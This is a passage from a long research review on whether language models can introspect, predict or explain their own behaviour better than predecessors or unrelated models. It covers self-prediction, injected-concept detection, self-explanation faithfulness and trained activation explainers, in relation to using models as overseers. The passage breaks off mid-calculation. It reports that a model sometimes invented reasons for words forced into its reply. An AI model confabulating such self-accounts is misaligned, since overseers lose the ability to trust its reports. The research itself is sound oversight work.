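Blandfort and Pawar's tuned Llama partly described the model it had been before it was tuned, which seems to be evidence to the contrary. But that experiment concerned a rate of behaviour over many questions. A model can't recompute such a rate on request, as it can a single short reply, so it may have to rely on what it learned about an earlier version of itself.

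### Resemblance as a rival explanation

GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies and were trained on different data. Any model is more similar to itself than to an unrelated model, and it might predict itself better for that reason alone. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* by comparing models with closely related models as well as unrelated ones.

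They used 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, and did no fine-tuning. For a pair of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", they measured each model's preference in two ways. One was the probability that the model assigns to each string of words:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

The other was the model's stated judgment. They asked it which sentence was better English, or whether a sentence was acceptable, and compared the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". If a model can introspect on its grammar, its stated judgments should match its own direct preferences more closely than they match any other model's, even a very similar model's.

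Song and colleagues correlated the stated judgments of every model A with the direct preferences of every model B, including A itself. The pairings ranged from a model with itself, through copies that had started from different random weights, base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and other members of the same family, to unrelated models. In simplified form, their analysis fits

r(A,B) = a + b × similarity(A,B) + c × same(A,B),

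where similarity is the correlation between the two models' direct preferences, and "same" is 1 when A and B are one model and 0 otherwise. Introspection would make c positive. On the 294 sentence pairs that divided the models, b was 0.10 and c was not positive. After the researchers allowed for similarity, the correlations for unrelated models and for members of the same family were about 0.05 *higher* than for a model with itself. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result, and so did an analysis of only the largest models.

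This is a good control that Binder and colleagues lacked, but the null result is less damaging to their finding than it looks. No correlation exceeded 0.25, and before the correction for similarity, a model's fit to itself and its fit to an unrelated model differed by only 0.03. This leaves little room for a self-advantage to appear. The models were also asked about English rather than about themselves, so a model could judge "The cats sleeps" correctly from text about grammar in its training data, without using its own probabilities. Song and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no correct continuation, but the models answered those more or less at random.

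The two studies also agree about models that have not been trained to predict their own behaviour. Binder and colleagues found that most such models' predictions fitted their own behaviour no better than they fitted another model's. What happens after self-prediction training is still an open question. Answering it would require an outside predictor nearly identical to the model it predicts. For example, two Llama models with different random starting weights could each be trained on the other's records as well as its own.

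### What resemblance predicts for a predecessor

If only resemblance matters, the corrected predecessor gap should be negative but shrink towards zero as the two versions become more alike, so a newer model should explain a near-identical predecessor almost exactly as well as it explains itself. At Song and colleagues' slope of 0.10, the correlation would be only 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 lower for a predecessor whose direct preferences correlate at 0.95 with the newer model's.

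Their data include pairings of a model with its immediate predecessor, because developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further. For judgments of grammar, pairings of base and instruction-tuned versions did not differ significantly from pairings of a model with itself. The analysis pools the two directions, so it can't show whether the newer version judged the older one better than the reverse.

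How does this fit with the changed-behaviour experiment, in which a model clearly favoured its present self over its predecessor? Averages over all prompts can hide a preference that shows only where two versions disagree. Suppose, for illustration, that two checkpoints behave identically on 95% of prompts, and that the match rates on the remaining 5% are those of Binder and colleagues. The overall gap is then

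0.05 × (21.7 − 35.4) = −0.7 points,

which most experiments would miss. On the prompts that changed, though, the gap is 13.7 points. A model that used only what it had in common with its predecessor would fit both versions equally well on those prompts. The changed-behaviour result is therefore the best evidence that self-prediction involves more than general resemblance, despite the lack of an outsider. It also means that a near-zero average gap is compatible with a newer model misdescribing its predecessor exactly where the two differ.

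### Whether resemblance counts as access

Some of the dispute is about definitions. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it is accurate and was caused in part by the internal state it describes. A model that works out its sampling temperature from the sentence it has just written would qualify. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) objects that a patient who reads a thermometer would then count as introspecting on a fever. It requires introspection to be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

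They applied this to the temperature test with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2, then classified its temperature as high or low. Besides the effect of "crazy" prompts, three of the four models reported a high temperature more often when the subject was fictional. In a follow-up, the researchers showed the sentences to all four models and asked each to guess the writer's temperature. Accuracy was no better than chance, and a model judging its own sentence while writing it did no better than another model reading it.

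Temperature is hard for a model to identify from its internal state because the setting acts after the network has computed its probabilities, so no activation holds it directly. A model could still have an advantage over other models, because it could detect words in its own sentence to which it had given low probability. The four models tested did not appear to use this advantage. They include two pairs of successive versions, but the paper gives no separate results for a newer version tested on its predecessor.

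In reply to both sides, Lindsey (2025) accepts in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that models predict themselves better than other models do, and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned abstractions. On this reading, the similarity result explains the advantage, because nothing is more similar to a model than itself. But Lindsey does not think this shows any awareness of internal processing and prefers to call it "self-modeling", which would limit "introspection" to reports about what is going on inside the model at the time. For someone choosing an explainer, this reading has the same consequence as Song and colleagues' account. A close relative shares most of the abstractions and so should share most of the access, and this applies to activations as well as behaviour.

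Lindsey tested introspection in the narrower sense by changing the models' activations. He recorded a model's activations on a prompt about a word such as "dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the difference to the residual stream while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before naming the concept, since otherwise it might have inferred the injection from what it had already written. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to notice one.

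In a related experiment, Lindsey forced an unlikely word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the matching concept into the model's activations earlier in the conversation, the model more often said the word was intended and sometimes invented a reason for it. Inserting the concept afterwards had no such effect. The model seems to have used a trace of what it had been about to say, which does not appear in the transcript.

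Lindsey asked each model only about itself and did not test, for example, whether Opus 4.1 could recognise a concept injected into Opus 4, so the study does not measure a predecessor gap. Opus 4 and 4.1, the newest and most capable models in the study, did best, which is evidence against the idea that models get worse at recognising their own internal states as they improve. Among the older models, though, success was not closely related to capability, and base models had no net success.

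### The reassessments of 2026

Singh and colleagues question what the models in Lindsey's experiment were detecting. An injection makes a model's state unusual, so a model that could detect only that something was odd would produce the same reports. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept but its activations are left unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Claude's pattern on the original task, but they also reported injections in gaslight trials. When the researchers offered a third answer, that the text had influenced the model, the models still could not tell the two kinds of interference apart. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models Lindsey had used. They also cite *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), which argues that models can notice an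 injection without reliably identifying the concept, and often guess a common word.

Singh and colleagues are less critical of *Looking Inward*. They accept that self-simulation meets their condition of privileged access, since it gives a model information that an outsider lacks. But they deny that it meets their other condition, that the model represents its own states *as* states, because a model can work out "Fuji" and pick out its second letter, "u", by thinking only about Mount Fuji.

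The advantage is less well established in other tasks. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found one without any fine-tuning. Their tasks include predicting the k-th word of a reply, with k up to 10, and identifying which of several paraphrased questions had produced a given reply. Across commercial and open models, self-predictions were better on average than other models' predictions of the same target (p = 0.021). Averaging over every pairing of explainer and target removes differences in skill, but the comparison did not control for how closely the explainer resembled the target.

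They also found that GPT-5.2 could partly predict how it would resolve ethical dilemmas after a long chain of reasoning, without writing the reasoning out. Its predictions matched its eventual choices more closely than its immediate answers did. This suggests that the 2024 failures on long texts were not a fixed limit, at least when the text ends in a choice between two options. This comparison did not include an outside explainer.

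Other studies from 2026 found no advantage or an inconsistent one:

- *Would this change your answer?* trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about how changes to a prompt would alter their answers. Each model also trained on claims about the other. The outsider did as well as the model itself in both directions.
- *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that a stronger Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B did show an advantage on themselves in one measure, the rate at which they would flip an answer.
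- Blandfort and Pawar gave models records of their own past behaviour and asked them to predict their rates on new questions. Their predictions correlated at 0.19 with the measured rates. Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records as an outsider, reached 0.28.

Most of these results fit the division already visible in 2024. A model's advantage in predicting itself is clearest for details of one short reply, which it can partly compute when asked. The advantage mostly disappears for habits and for responses to pressure or altered prompts, where a capable outsider with good records does as well or better. The flip-rate result is an exception, and the studies differ in too many other ways to show that the kind of question is the cause. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. The results may also differ when a model gives reasons instead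 of a one-word forecast, since *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of themselves help predict their behaviour more than outsiders' explanations do.

In an experiment described by Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and others fine-tuned GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary buyers. Each buyer weighed five attributes of a product, such as a flat or a refrigerator, according to random weights that never appeared in the training data. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned model for the weights, its reports correlated at 0.54 with those that drove its choices. The original GPT-4o, asked to guess them, reached only 0.10. The older checkpoint had seen none of the choices, so the comparison measures what fine-tuning added to the newer model, not privileged access. But it also shows that, although the two checkpoints were closely related, their similarity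 did not help the older one explain something only the newer one had learned.

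## Models' stated reasons, tested against reasons supplied by other models

A model's stated reason for an answer is harder to grade than a prediction that the second letter of a reply will be "u", because nobody has the true reason to compare it with. Researchers have often tested stated reasons by planting a misleading hint in a question and checking whether the model mentions it, but such hints mislead recent models less often, which leaves these tests little to measure. According to *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, findings on whether self-explanations reflect what produced an answer are mixed to negative.

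*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, published in February 2026, grades explanations by how much they help a reader predict the model's answers to similar questions. A stated reason that reflects how the model decides should improve those predictions.

### Measuring what an explanation helps predict

The researchers gave a target model a short profile and asked a question about the person, such as whether an employee would soon leave the company and why. They then found a second profile in the same dataset that differed in one or two details and asked the target the same question in a separate run. Using real profiles avoided the impossible people that automatic editing had produced, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40.

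Another model, the *predictor*, had to guess the target's answer about the second profile. It saw both profiles and the target's answer about the first. It guessed once without the target's explanation of that answer and once with it. The score is the *normalised simulatability gain*:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The denominator is the room for improvement. An NSG of 1 means the explanations made prediction perfect, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative value means they made it worse. For GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. They gained 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, so the NSG is about 35%.

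The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and averaged the results of five predictors. The 7,000 pairs of questions came from seven datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and dilemmas for self-driving cars. Every model's explanations helped on average, with an NSG between 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B and 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The score rose with size in the Qwen 3 family but not among the commercial models, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower (28.4%) than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 (33.8%). Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with human judges as well as models and also found that explanations helped.

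Random variation in the targets' answers explains only part of the shortfall from 100%. A predictor that always gave Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would reach 77.8%, while the model's explanations achieved 35.6%.

Some explanations were badly wrong. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrongly after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car with failed brakes could stay on course and kill four men inside it, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to stay on course, saying that a car should not steer into people. When the researchers swapped the men and women, both models chose to swerve. Explanations helped least on these dilemmas, with an average NSG of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's NSG on the dilemmas was −30.4%, so a predictor would have done better to ignore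 its explanations.

### Another model's explanation helps almost as much

An explanation might help a predictor even if it contains nothing specific to the target. Without explanations, the predictors too often expected the target to change its answer. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change in 35.4% of the cases where the target's answer had stayed the same. Explanations cut this to 18.2%, but any sensible account of the first answer might have had a similar effect.

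The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer to the original question. They used the three strongest models in each family.

| Target family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another family's explanation | Advantage in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
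| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

Models' own explanations did better than those supplied by other models in every family. The Gemma result is striking because most of the other models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are much stronger than Gemma.

The advantage is small, though. Explanations from another model family provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Even for GPT-5, the 4.3 points of NSG amount to roughly one more correct prediction per hundred.

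The predictors in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* may have missed some of what the explanations contained. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examined a related test in which a language model reads explanations of a text classifier and predicts the classifier's output. The predictors there seemed mostly to classify the texts on their own. For one group of medical professions, they scored 0.712 both with a description that linked "dentist" to teeth and dentistry and with one that only listed professors and scholarship as signs against "dentist". If the predictors in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also made little use of the explanations, the true advantage of self-explanation could be larger than the table suggests.

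### Could models be reading their own notes?

Most of the targets write a chain of reasoning before they answer. A model explaining itself can use this text, but the outside model that supplies a substitute explanation has no access to it. The advantage might therefore come from having the text, which would help any model. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and point to the Gemma 3 models, which don't write a chain of reasoning but still had an advantage of 1.7 points. Access to the reasoning therefore can't account for the whole advantage, but it could account for much of it, since Gemma's advantage was the smallest of the five. Gemma's advantage fell to 0.8 points, with an interval of 0.1 to 1.4, when the weakest Gemma model was included.

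A further experiment tests this more directly. The researchers swapped explanations between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at different reasoning settings. With reasoning turned off, Sonnet's own explanations gave an NSG of 33.9%, and GPT-5.2's explanations gave 30.5% for the same target. For GPT-5.2 as the target, the figures were 31.6% with its own explanations and 22.7% with Sonnet's. As with GPT-4o and Llama in the previous section, adding the two advantages cancels differences in skill:

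(33.9 − 30.5) + (31.6 − 22.7) = 12.3 points.

With reasoning set to high, the total was 12.1 points. If the advantage depended on the trace, it should have shrunk when the trace was gone.

### No explainer came from the target's own family

Each outside model had explained its own answer, which happened to match the target's. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would leave her job. GPT-5.2 emphasized that she had been there for less than three years, while Sonnet emphasized that her pay was low for her age and education. The second profile gave her a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's second answer when given that model's own explanation, and were wrong when given the other's.

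The two models weighed the facts differently, and each described its own weighting well enough to be useful. But an outsider with records of GPT-5.2's earlier answers might also have inferred that GPT-5.2 gives weight to length of service. Testing for privileged access, as defined earlier, requires comparing explainers that have the same evidence, and here the outsiders' only evidence about the target was the shared answer.

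The researchers also excluded explainers from the target's own family, so no newer or larger model from that family explained a target. They never substituted GPT-5.2's explanations for GPT-5 mini's, or Qwen 3 32B's for Qwen 3 8B's. This leaves open the similarity account from the previous section. A closely related model probably weights the facts similarly, so its reasons might serve almost as well as the target's own.

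Part of the missing comparison would take little compute, because all 18 models have already explained their answers and only the predictors would need to run again. If similarity matters, Qwen 3 32B's explanations should help predict Qwen 3 8B's answers better than an unrelated model's explanations do. Measuring a predecessor gap would also require the newer model and an unrelated one to explain the answers of both the newer model and its predecessor. Both explainers would need to be told which model gave which answers and be given the same records.

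The study followed one model family, the open Olmo 3, through training. NSG was flat or falling during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and rose during most of the later training that turns it into an assistant. It reached 34.3% at the last 32B reasoning checkpoint. Self-explanation therefore did not generally decline as these models developed. However, each checkpoint explained only itself. Swapping explanations between checkpoints would directly compare a model with its predecessors.

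### Predicting whether an answer will be right

A model's ability to predict its own correctness is easier to compare across versions. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned several models on records of which exam questions a target model had answered correctly, then asked them whether the target would get a new question right. They tested every pairing of predictor and target in a set that included a predecessor. The predictors saw the question but not the target's answer, because a model that sees the answer can check it against its own knowledge.

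Two of the models were Qwen2.5 7B and its successor, Qwen3 8B. The accuracies were:

| Model making the prediction | About Qwen2.5 7B | About Qwen3 8B | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 73.8% | 76.6% | −2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.8% | 74.9% | −2.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.1% | 75.1% | −2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 75.0% | −2.4 |

The successor advantage is 73.8 − 72.8 = 1.0 point. The raw predecessor gap is −2.8 points, so Qwen3 predicted itself better than its predecessor. But Mistral and Llama also predicted Qwen3 better than its predecessor. Subtracting Mistral's difference leaves a corrected gap of −0.8 points, and subtracting Llama's leaves −0.4. With about 3,500 test questions, each score has a sampling error of around 0.7 points, so neither corrected gap is distinguishable from zero.

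Xiao and colleagues repeated the comparison without fine-tuning and scored it by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5. Qwen3 scored 0.823 on its predecessor, Qwen2.5, and 0.794 on itself, a raw predecessor gap of +0.029. A new model that judges the old one better than itself would worry an overseer, but the outsiders also scored higher on Qwen2.5, by 0.004 for Llama, 0.047 for Mistral and 0.060 for Gemma 3 4B. The corrected gap is therefore positive with Llama as the outsider and negative with the other two. Qwen2.5's correctness seems to have been easier to judge in this setting, and there is no consistent sign that Qwen3 has a special difficulty judging itself.

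Skill mattered far more when the models could see the answers. Gemma 3 4B judged its own answers with 68.7% accuracy, while Gemma 3 27B judged the same answers with 83.1% accuracy and its own with 82.5%. The larger model could probably answer more of the questions correctly, which is useful in an overseer but is not evidence about access to the smaller model's internal states.

### Questions on which the models disagree

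Xiao and colleagues concluded that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. In April 2026, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues argued in *Masked by Consensus* that this conclusion was premature, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions.

They worked with activations instead of asking the models anything. They ran each question through Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B and recorded the activations at the question's last token, before the model answered. They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that take activations as input, to predict whether a given target model would answer correctly. One probe used the target's own activations, and others used those of another model reading the same question. The comparison tests what information the activations contain, whether or not the model could put it into words.

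On the full set of questions, a model's own activations had no reliable advantage over another model's. This may be because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Suppose a probe could tell perfectly from Gemma's activations whether Gemma would answer a factual question correctly, and those activations contained nothing about Llama. The probe's predictions would still be right for Llama about 80% of the time. It could therefore match a probe on Llama's own activations, even if those held information available nowhere else.

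Ashuach and colleagues therefore kept the probes trained on all questions but scored them only on those that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the target's own activations now did better than the other model's by about 5%, for all three models on all three datasets. This advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew from about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network. This fits with the model retrieving a fact from memory, since it is hard to tell from another model's activations whether the target remembers an obscure actor's birthplace. Much of the signal came from the subject of the question. Probes given the model's activations for only the names and nouns kept between 54% and 75% of their performance above chance on the factual datasets.

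On mathematical questions, the target model's own activations had no advantage over other models' activations at any depth. A problem's difficulty seems to depend mostly on the problem itself, which every model receives as input. On one of the two mathematics datasets, the other models' activations did better than the target's, though only 142 to 216 questions remained in that dataset after removing those on which the models agreed.

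Scoring only the disagreements puts predictions from other models at a disadvantage. In the example above, the probe that estimates Gemma's chances of success would be wrong about Llama on every remaining question. The advantage of using a model's own activations is good evidence that they hold information about its memory, but it overstates how much an overseer would gain by using them on ordinary questions, where the full-set results apply.

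Ashuach and colleagues also added Qwen3 32B, a newer and larger relative, to the outside models available for predicting Qwen2.5 7B. On the full factual sets, the best outside model beat Qwen2.5's own activations by 0.005 to 0.010 in AUC. On the disagreements, Qwen2.5's own activations did better by about 0.015, so even a much larger successor apparently could not replace them. The predecessor gap can't be calculated from the published results, which give only the margin over the best outside model and not Qwen3's separate scores on Qwen2.5 and on itself.

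The near-zero corrected gap in Xiao and colleagues' grid was calculated over all questions, so agreement between the two Qwen versions could be masking a difference there too. Scoring the same predictions only on questions that one version got right and the other got wrong would show whether it is.

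## Llama 3.1 explained by itself, its predecessor and its larger sibling

The probes in the previous section estimated a model's chance of answering correctly from its activations, but a probe outputs only a score. Li and colleagues trained language models to describe activations in words. In a study first published in November 2025 and revised in February 2026, they had five models explain the same target, Llama 3.1 8B. The five were the target itself; its predecessor, Llama 3 8B; Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a later checkpoint that Meta had fine-tuned to follow instructions; the larger sibling, Llama 3.1 70B; and Qwen3 8B, an unrelated model from Alibaba.

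The related models explained only Llama 3.1, not themselves, so this part of the study fills one column of the explainer-by-target grid. That column is enough to measure how much an explainer's performance drops as it becomes less like its target.

### From a list of numbers to a description

The main task was to say what a feature of Llama 3.1 8B responds to. Li and colleagues took the features from published sparse autoencoders and the correct descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database where language models have labelled features using example texts. The explainer received only the feature's direction, without the example texts that GPT-4 had needed to explain GPT-2's neurons.

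A model normally looks up each token of its prompt in a table to get h(0), the list of numbers that starts the residual stream. The researchers wrote a prompt asking which inputs activate a certain direction at a certain layer. At one position in the prompt, they replaced the looked-up list with the direction itself, which is 4,096 numbers long. The explainer then processed the prompt as usual and wrote its answer. Explainers struggled with features from outside the residual stream, perhaps because their format differed from that of the residual stream, where they were inserted.

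Fine-tuning adjusted the explainer's weights to reduce

loss = −average of log p(correct explanation | question).

An explainer that gives the correct description a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that example, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. The target's weights stayed frozen. The study's other two tasks, described below, used the same loss with different questions.

Activations in the 70B model are 8,192 numbers long, so a direction from the 8B model does not fit. The researchers therefore multiplied it by a matrix, the *projection*:

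inserted list = Π × direction,

where Π has 8,192 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 33.6 million numbers, and each layer of the target has its own. In one version, Π started out random. In the other, both Llamas first read the same web texts, and the researchers fitted Π to turn the small model's activations into the large model's. Later work has developed such adapters further. Qwen also got a random projection, although its activations are 4,096 numbers long too.

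For comparison, the researchers used SelfIE, an earlier method that inserts the direction into a model without fine-tuning and asks for "the meaning of the word" at that position. The answer depends heavily on how large the inserted numbers are, so they tried five scales and kept the best description, which favors SelfIE in the comparison. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-interpretation without training works unpredictably and sometimes produces plausible descriptions that are entirely made up.

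### The predecessor did as well as the target

Li and colleagues tested the explainers on 1,550 features held out from training. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini scored how closely each description matched Neuronpedia's label. A simulator provided a second score, as in OpenAI's work on GPT-2.

The explainers also described whole activations, which are mixtures of many features and which they had never trained on. Nobody had labelled these activations, so only the simulator could score the descriptions. All scores are out of 100, and most have standard errors between 0.6 and 1.0.

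| Explainer | Relation to Llama 3.1 8B | Features (judge) | Features (simulator) | Whole activations (simulator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Itself | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Predecessor | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Later checkpoint | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained projection | Larger sibling | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random projection | Larger sibling | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
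| Qwen3 8B | Unrelated | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SelfIE | Itself, not fine-tuned | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| Lookup of the nearest training feature | Not a model | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |

The experiment tested whether Llama 3.1 8B has privileged access to its own features. The results support this on every measure when it is compared with Qwen, but not when it is compared with Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B scored 0.8 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B by the judge and 0.4 points lower on whole activations, and neither difference is statistically significant. The predecessor seems to share whatever access Llama 3.1 has to its own features.

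In that comparison, an older model explained a newer one, which gives q(O,N). The predecessor gap needs q(N,O), where a newer model explains an older one, but nobody trained Llama 3.1 to describe the features of Llama 3.

In the Instruct row, a newer model does explain an older one. With Instruct as N and the base model as O, the successor advantage is 77.1 − 76.2 = 0.9 points by the judge, −2.4 by the simulator and −2.8 on whole activations. Instruction tuning did not make the model better at explaining the checkpoint it came from, and probably made it a little worse.

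Size did not help either. With the pre-trained projection, the 70B model was 2.1 points behind the target on the judge's score, level with it on the simulator's score, and 15.9 points behind on whole activations. Li and colleagues conclude that matching the target matters more than having nine times the parameters. This is a fair reading of two of the three measures, but the projection complicates the comparison.

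The 70B model was trained with LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that learns a small correction to each matrix and leaves the original unchanged. The projection was trained the same way, but it started as 33.6 million random numbers, so a small correction probably left it mostly random. LoRA itself was not a handicap for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 76.0 with it and 76.2 without, but that model had no projection to learn. The random-projection row is therefore poor evidence about what large models can do.

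On whole activations, Qwen and both versions of the 70B model did worse than the simple lookup and worse than Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning. This is probably because a projection learned from single features converts whole activations badly. Models that had learned to describe features would probably understand something about mixtures of them. The pre-trained projection had been fitted to whole activations from the same collection of web texts as the test, and with it the 70B model's score rose from 12.6 to 33.8.

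### Faulty labels

Neuronpedia's labels scored 43.3 with the simulator, while the explainer trained on such labels scored 45.1. For example, one feature is active on phrases like "rather than". Its label describes technical terms from computing, while the fine-tuned Llama described phrases that mark a comparison or contrast. Pepper and colleagues also found that their self-reading model outperformed the labels it was trained on. This is possible because label errors differ from one feature to the next, so an explainer that learns the general pattern avoids many of them.

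A wrong label lowers every explainer's score on that feature, so it should have little effect on the ranking within the table, but it does hide differences near the top. In the check of 100 zero-graded descriptions discussed earlier, bad labels accounted for more of the zeros than bad explanations did. An explainer that described every feature perfectly would therefore score well below 100, and the near-tie between Llama 3.1 and its predecessor may partly reflect that lower ceiling. The simulator scores, which do not depend on the test labels, were also nearly equal, which is some reassurance that the two models are close.

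The judge seems adequate. It and a human annotator each compared 100 pairs of descriptions, deciding which was better or that the two were equal. Their verdicts matched on 64 pairs, and they preferred opposite descriptions on only 3.

### Similar activations give a head start

To find out why the predecessor did so well and the larger sibling less well, Li and colleagues compared the models' activations at the same layer and token of the same texts. Similarity to Llama 3.1 8B was 96.6% for Llama 3 8B, 85.3% for Instruct, 21.5% for the 70B model after the pre-trained projection, and 0.1% for Qwen. A second measure, based on whether each feature was active in the same places in both models, gave 93.7%, 88.6%, 54.3% and 0.1% respectively. Explanation quality mostly followed the same order.

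What each of the 4,096 numbers means depends on a network's random starting weights, so two models trained from separate starts would have almost nothing in common on this measure. Given the figure for Llama 3, Llama 3.1 8B evidently continued from weights it shares with Llama 3 8B, and the paper describes further training on longer texts and more languages. The tie between them is therefore evidence about versions that developers produce by continued training. It may not apply to a successor trained from scratch, as GPT-4o may have been after GPT-4.

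Qwen uses a different coordinate system from Llama, so by the same logic its 0.1% does not mean that it lacks Llama's concepts. Fine-tuning trained it to translate well enough to score 70.3, almost 12 points above the lookup, so raw similarity alone does not determine an explainer's final score. The clearest evidence that similarity still matters comes from the two 70B rows, which differ only in the projection's starting values. Better alignment added 10.2 points by the judge and 21.2 on whole activations.

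Varying the amount of training data gave similar evidence. With 1,024 features per layer, 0.8% of the total, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% of its final judge score (about 54 points), while Qwen reached 35% (about 25 points). With all the data, the gap shrank from 29 points to 6. Belinda Li, the study's first author, argues in an essay for MIT CSAIL that an outside explainer must learn to translate the target model's format before it can describe anything, while a model explaining itself can reuse mechanisms it already has. On these numbers, most of a model's advantage in describing its own features disappears once an outside explainer has enough labels.

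A head start can still be very useful when labels are hard to obtain. Llama 3 8B would presumably have the same head start, but the published learning curves cover only Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen and the lookup.

### A later Gemma explains the base model better than the base model does

Li and colleagues repeated the judged part of the test on Google's Gemma 2 9B, and here the later checkpoint won clearly.

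| Explainer | Score on Gemma 2 9B's features (judge) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 57.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.5 |
| Lookup of the nearest training feature | 32.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SelfIE | 24.1 |

The successor advantage is 13.7 points before rounding, far larger than any difference between close relatives in the Llama experiment. The researchers think the abilities Gemma gained from instruction tuning outweighed the small shift in its activations. In the first section's terms, the difference in general skill, s(N) − s(O), was larger than the loss of affinity.

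It is unclear why the same step did nothing for Llama. Style may affect the judge's scores, since language models wrote the labels and an instruction-tuned explainer may phrase its descriptions more like theirs. In the Llama experiment, Instruct scored highest with the judge but below the base model with the simulator. A simulator score for Gemma would help settle this, but none was published. A style effect of 13.7 points would be surprisingly large, so some of the advantage is probably real.

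This doesn't mean that the newer Gemma explains its predecessor better than it explains itself. A gain in skill should help Gemma Instruct just as much with its own features, but nobody measured whether it does.

### Working out the correction on patching scores

The second task has results for all four pairings of two models as explainer and target, which is enough to work through the correction for target difficulty. It used activation patching on pairs of sentences like the Paris and Rome ones in the first section. The researchers divided the target's layers into four blocks, recorded the activations at one token of the Rome sentence, averaged them over a block, and wrote the average into that block while the target processed the Paris sentence. The explainer received the Paris sentence, the block, the token and the averaged activation. It had to predict whether the target's answer would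 change and what the answer would be. The researchers could check both predictions by running the target, so this task doesn't have faulty labels like Neuronpedia's.

Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B each learned to explain both models. The scores are the percentage of explanations that were right on both points:

| Explainer | Target: Qwen3 8B | Target: Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 64.0 | 41.7 |
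| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1 | 48.6 |

Read along the bottom row, Llama explained Qwen better than it explained itself, by 54.1 − 48.6 = 5.5 points. If Qwen had been Llama's predecessor, this would look like the blindness to oneself that an overseer would worry about. But Qwen also found Qwen easier, by 64.0 − 41.7 = 22.3 points. The corrected gap is

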